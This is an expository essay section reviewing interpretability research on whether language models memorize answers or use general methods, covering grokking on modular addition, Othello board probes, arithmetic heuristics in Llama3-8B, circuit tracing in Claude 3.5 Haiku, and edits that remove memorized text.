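*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Peter Sarnak has proposed an "AlphaZero Test" of whether a model can devise its own methods. A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. The conjecture, made in 1916, limits the size of certain whole numbers that arise from an infinite product. Pierre Deligne completed its proof in 1974 using a large body of modern geometry. A program that proved the conjecture without that geometry would have had to invent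 a substitute. A program that failed could still be very good at mathematics, since no human has met that standard either.

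## What the internal workings of models show

Block's psychologism makes a model's internal processing decisive, and researchers can examine that processing directly in any model whose parameters they have.

### Reading and altering a model's activity

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's list separately. The MLP consists of thousands of simple units called neurons. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations, and they change with the prompt while the model's parameters stay the same.

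Researchers train a probe, a small separate program that receives only the model's activations and predicts something about the prompt. If a probe can correctly predict whether a sentence is about one cat or several, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Researchers therefore also alter the activations and check whether the output changes to match. They can delete some of the activations, which they call ablation, or replace them with activations from a different prompt. If replacing the activations for "several cats" with those for "one cat" makes the model write "is" instead of "are", the model was using that information to choose the verb.

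### A network that adds by rotation

The most complete account of this kind concerns a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from zero at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 100 + 50 = 37. They trained a one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

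The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the others, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the network's parameters. As Millière and Buckner explain it, the network represents numbers as rotations and adds them by combining the rotations. It does this at five speeds, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies. For a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113, so that the number *a* becomes a rotation by the angle *wa*. The network stores the sine and cosine of that angle, does the same for *b*, and combines them:

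cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the network never has to subtract 113. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score is 1 if *c* is correct and lower otherwise, but at a single frequency some wrong answers score very close to 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five frequencies. The table shows the scores for 100 + 50 and weights the frequencies equally, which the network does only roughly.

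| Frequency *k* | Score of 37 (correct) | Score of 45 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

This procedure works the same way whether or not a sum was in the training data. To check that the network relies on it, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output, and its performance fell to chance. When they kept the five frequencies and removed everything else, its error fell by 70%. If the network still depended on stored sums, that removal should have increased its error.

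They also ran these checks on earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorized the training sums and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the trigonometric procedure gradually took over on the training sums, but the network still failed on new ones. After that, the memorized part faded and the score on new sums rose sharply. The change seems to be caused by weight decay, a training setting that constantly shrinks the parameters. The general procedure works with smaller parameters than the memorized answers need, so the shrinking favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never switched to the general procedure.

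An examiner who tested the network on new sums after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorized answers, although most of the general procedure was already in place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorized answers. Failing on new questions therefore does not prove that a model lacks a general method.

### How large a network must be to memorize first

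Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that networks with more than enough room to memorize the training answers still learned modular division without memorizing first. They trained small two-layer networks on half of all the problems and measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter, far below the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues found in their models. With 113 as the modulus, the answers to the training problems come to about 43,000 bits, so a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store them.

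Song and Ye's explanation is that large networks memorize so quickly that they finish before learning to divide, while small ones learn to divide first. They timed how long each network took to memorize the same amount of random answers, which can only be memorized. By one of their fitted formulas, this takes about 3,100 passes if the answers fill half the network's capacity but only 37 if they fill a tenth.

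The network size at which memorizing becomes faster was a good guide to where grokking began, though it was typically about 48% too high. The formulas also predicted that with a modulus above about 168, there would be no size at which networks consistently memorized first. Song and Ye still found such sizes at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. They had to recalibrate the predictions for other tasks and training settings, so nobody can use these numbers to tell whether a chatbot memorized its arithmetic.

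The trigonometric method appears in more than one model design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers presented as pictures.

### The Othello board

*Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original paper on the network trained on lists of Othello moves, also describes a search for a representation of the board inside that network. The researchers trained one probe for each of the 64 squares to classify the square as black, white or empty. According to Goldstein and Levinstein in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

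Goldstein and Levinstein point out that even if the activations recorded only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board itself. The original researchers therefore edited the activations to correspond to a different position. In some situations, the network then produced moves that suited the altered board, which would not have happened if only the probe had been working out the position.

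A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found the same information using much simpler probes that only compute weighted sums of activations. These probes work if they label each piece "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, rather than black or white. A weighted sum can hardly work out the rules of Othello, so the activations must already represent the board. Simple arithmetic on the activations was also enough to control the network's moves.

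Later critics accepted that the network represents the board but doubted that it computes the board with a general rule for flipping pieces. In their view, it uses a collection of local rules, each covering a few squares in a particular arrangement. The 2023 follow-up had already reported hints that several separate mechanisms predict legal moves near the end of a game. A score of 99.98% legal moves does not establish whether the network uses a general rule, because a large enough collection of local rules could cover almost every position that comes up.

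*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) raises a different worry, that probes can pick up accidental correlations. It uses a new test designed to avoid this on seven kinds of model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and presents the results as more direct evidence that such models represent the board. The results address the doubt about probes but not the one about the patchwork.

### Many narrow rules for arithmetic

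Arithmetic looks messier in large language models, which were not trained mainly to add. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To test a component, they ran the model on this prompt and on another, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied the component's activity from the second run into the first. The component mattered if this made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38. The components they found this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts.

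Attention brings the two numbers and the operator together at the end of the prompt, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, are enough. One of them is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range slightly more probable. No such neuron can give the answer alone. But if two hypothetical neurons did the same for results from 130 to 165 and for results ending in 8, 158 would be the only number that all three made more probable.

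Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules of this kind. They conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorized answers. The heuristics were the main source of correct answers from early in training, so there was no sudden switch like the one in Nanda and colleagues' network.

Nikankin and colleagues have good evidence against a table of sums, because a neuron that responds to every result from 150 to 180 is not storing one problem. The heuristics they describe are less clearly different from an algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' network also adds up scores from several sources, none of which is reliable alone, but each of its frequencies applies one formula to every pair of numbers, whereas most heuristics apply only to some pairs. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the mechanism only on problems that the model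 got right, with numbers and results up to 1,000, which Llama3-8B treats as single tokens. Other researchers have reported trigonometric features in language models too, and Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as part of a more complex mechanism.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. The part that handled the 6 and the 9 was also active in text without a written sum, for example when the model had to infer a journal's year of publication from its volume number. That is hard to explain if the model had only stored "36 + 59 = 95", although it may well have stored that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, as people do. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described carrying the one, which does not match the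 traced pathways, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence of its method.

The same researchers also studied rhyme. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and its internal representation of that word was active before it began the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", Claude wrote a line that led up to "green". A stored couplet could explain the original rhyme, but not a new line built towards a word the researchers had chosen. However, the researchers studied a simplified substitute for parts of the model, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

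### Facts that can only be looked up

No procedure can derive a person's sport from their name. A team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. They used ablation to narrow the lookup to five early MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, that turn the tokens of a name into a sport. They could not explain how these layers do it.

The team came to think there might be nothing more to explain. In a task that allows generalization, many examples share useful features, such as edges in photographs. In pure memorization, the only useful features are ones like "is LeBron James", which apply to a single case. The simplest description of the neurons is then a list of how strongly each responds to each name, and the network's output is a sum of such lists. Of the mechanisms found so far inside language models, fact recall is therefore the closest to Block's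 machine.

The argument is plausible but easy to take too far. Failing to find structure doesn't prove there is none, since it could be well hidden. The team also concedes that the same description fits any network with finitely many possible inputs. And the task was not purely a test of memorisation, since the last token of a name alone allowed better guesses than chance, perhaps because some surnames are more common in some sports. The team calls such mixtures "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compares them to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a speaker has to remember "children".

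### Separating memory from reasoning

If recall and reasoning use different parts of a model, researchers might be able to remove one and keep the other. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, switched off attention in one layer at a time in Pythia and GPT-Neo models, so that each token in that layer received information only from itself. Doing this in later layers stopped the models from reciting memorized passages but largely preserved their scores on general tests, while doing it in earlier layers reduced both recitation and test scores.

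In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured how sharply the error of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 rises when its parameters move in different directions, averaged over about 20 million tokens. A direction that many texts rely on has a high average, while one that matters only for a particular memorized passage has an average near zero, because other passages depend on other directions. The researchers then deleted the directions with the lowest averages from the MLPs of three layers.

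After the edit, the model recited 3.4% of a set of training passages, down from 99.9%. It recited 16.1% of a set of famous quotations not used to tune the edit. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on different tasks.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
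| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic was narrow. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original, up to 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on factual questions fell most for rarer kinds of facts. It fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies but hardly changed for common facts such as countries' largest cities.

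Merullo and colleagues consider it possible that the model had memorized its sums, but they point out that precise calculation might also need parameters that few other tasks use. Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics would need such parameters, since a neuron that responds only to results from 150 to 180 is useless for most text. The edit removes whatever the model rarely uses, which includes memorized passages but could also include mechanisms for calculation.

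Recitation is also the easiest of these abilities to break. If the edited model got each token right 95% of the time, it would recite a 48-token passage without error only 9% of the time. A true-or-false question needs only one word, which a model can get right by luck. Merullo and colleagues present a logic problem as an example of improved reasoning, but the edited model made the same mistake as the original halfway through, and its last step happened to make the mistake harmless. The difference between arithmetic and questions about a supplied text is more convincing, because both have short answers.

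Hong and colleagues altered activations instead of parameters, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question in the MMLU-Pro test required, and added other sets of mathematical and factual questions. They then subtracted a model's average activations on the memory questions from its average on the reasoning questions. In Llama3-8B, a question's position along the resulting direction correlated closely with GPT-4o's rating (0.84). Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle.

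Pushing Llama3-8B towards the reasoning end raised its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 49.0% to 53.1%. Pushing it towards memory raised its score on a test of obscure facts from 33.4% to 35.6%. Gains ranged from 15.5 points for one model on the reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro to less than one point for another. Pushing the models towards memory lowered their scores more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly memorized GSM8K.

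The direction clearly separates two kinds of question, but it may not separate two ways of answering them, since a model could recognize a mathematics problem as one that calls for reasoning and still recall the answer. The pushes are better evidence because they changed the scores, though they might work by making the model write out more steps. Hong and colleagues also tested the pushes on 184 questions that Llama3-8B had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's rating. Accuracy rose from zero to 21%, but because the model had got all of these questions wrong, any disturbance could only raise the score.

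### One task at a time

Recall of athletes' sports fits a lookup table, Llama3-8B's arithmetic fits a set of heuristics, and modular addition fits a general procedure. These findings are compatible because the tasks differ in how much pattern there is to learn. An athlete's name gives almost no clue to the sport, while modular addition follows a rule in every case. Web text contains both kinds of material and many mixtures of them, so a language model trained on it probably contains all three kinds of mechanism.

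A mechanism can be closely tied to its task. *A Toy Model of Universality* notes that the trigonometric method is specific to modular addition. It works because the numbers wrap around. Ordinary sums do not wrap around, although their last digits do. In Llama3-8B, about 45% of the neurons important to each of the four arithmetic operations matter only for that operation, so someone who knew exactly how the model adds would still have to investigate how it multiplies.

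The choice of tasks also limits what the results can show. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a one-layer network, and they warn that larger models use more and bigger mechanisms for harder tasks. Researchers therefore pick tasks with short answers and clear rules, which are more likely than most to have a simple mechanism. Writing a proof or settling a legal question takes thousands of tokens, and each token can depend on different parts of the model.

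These methods also require access to a model's parameters, which OpenAI has not released for GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders have only the finished proofs from its solutions to Erdős's problems and the record of the attempts. Even with full access, they would need a standard for judging what they found, and Block did not say how rich processing has to be. A few thousand overlapping rules for subtraction are much richer than a table but much less uniform than the method children learn at school.
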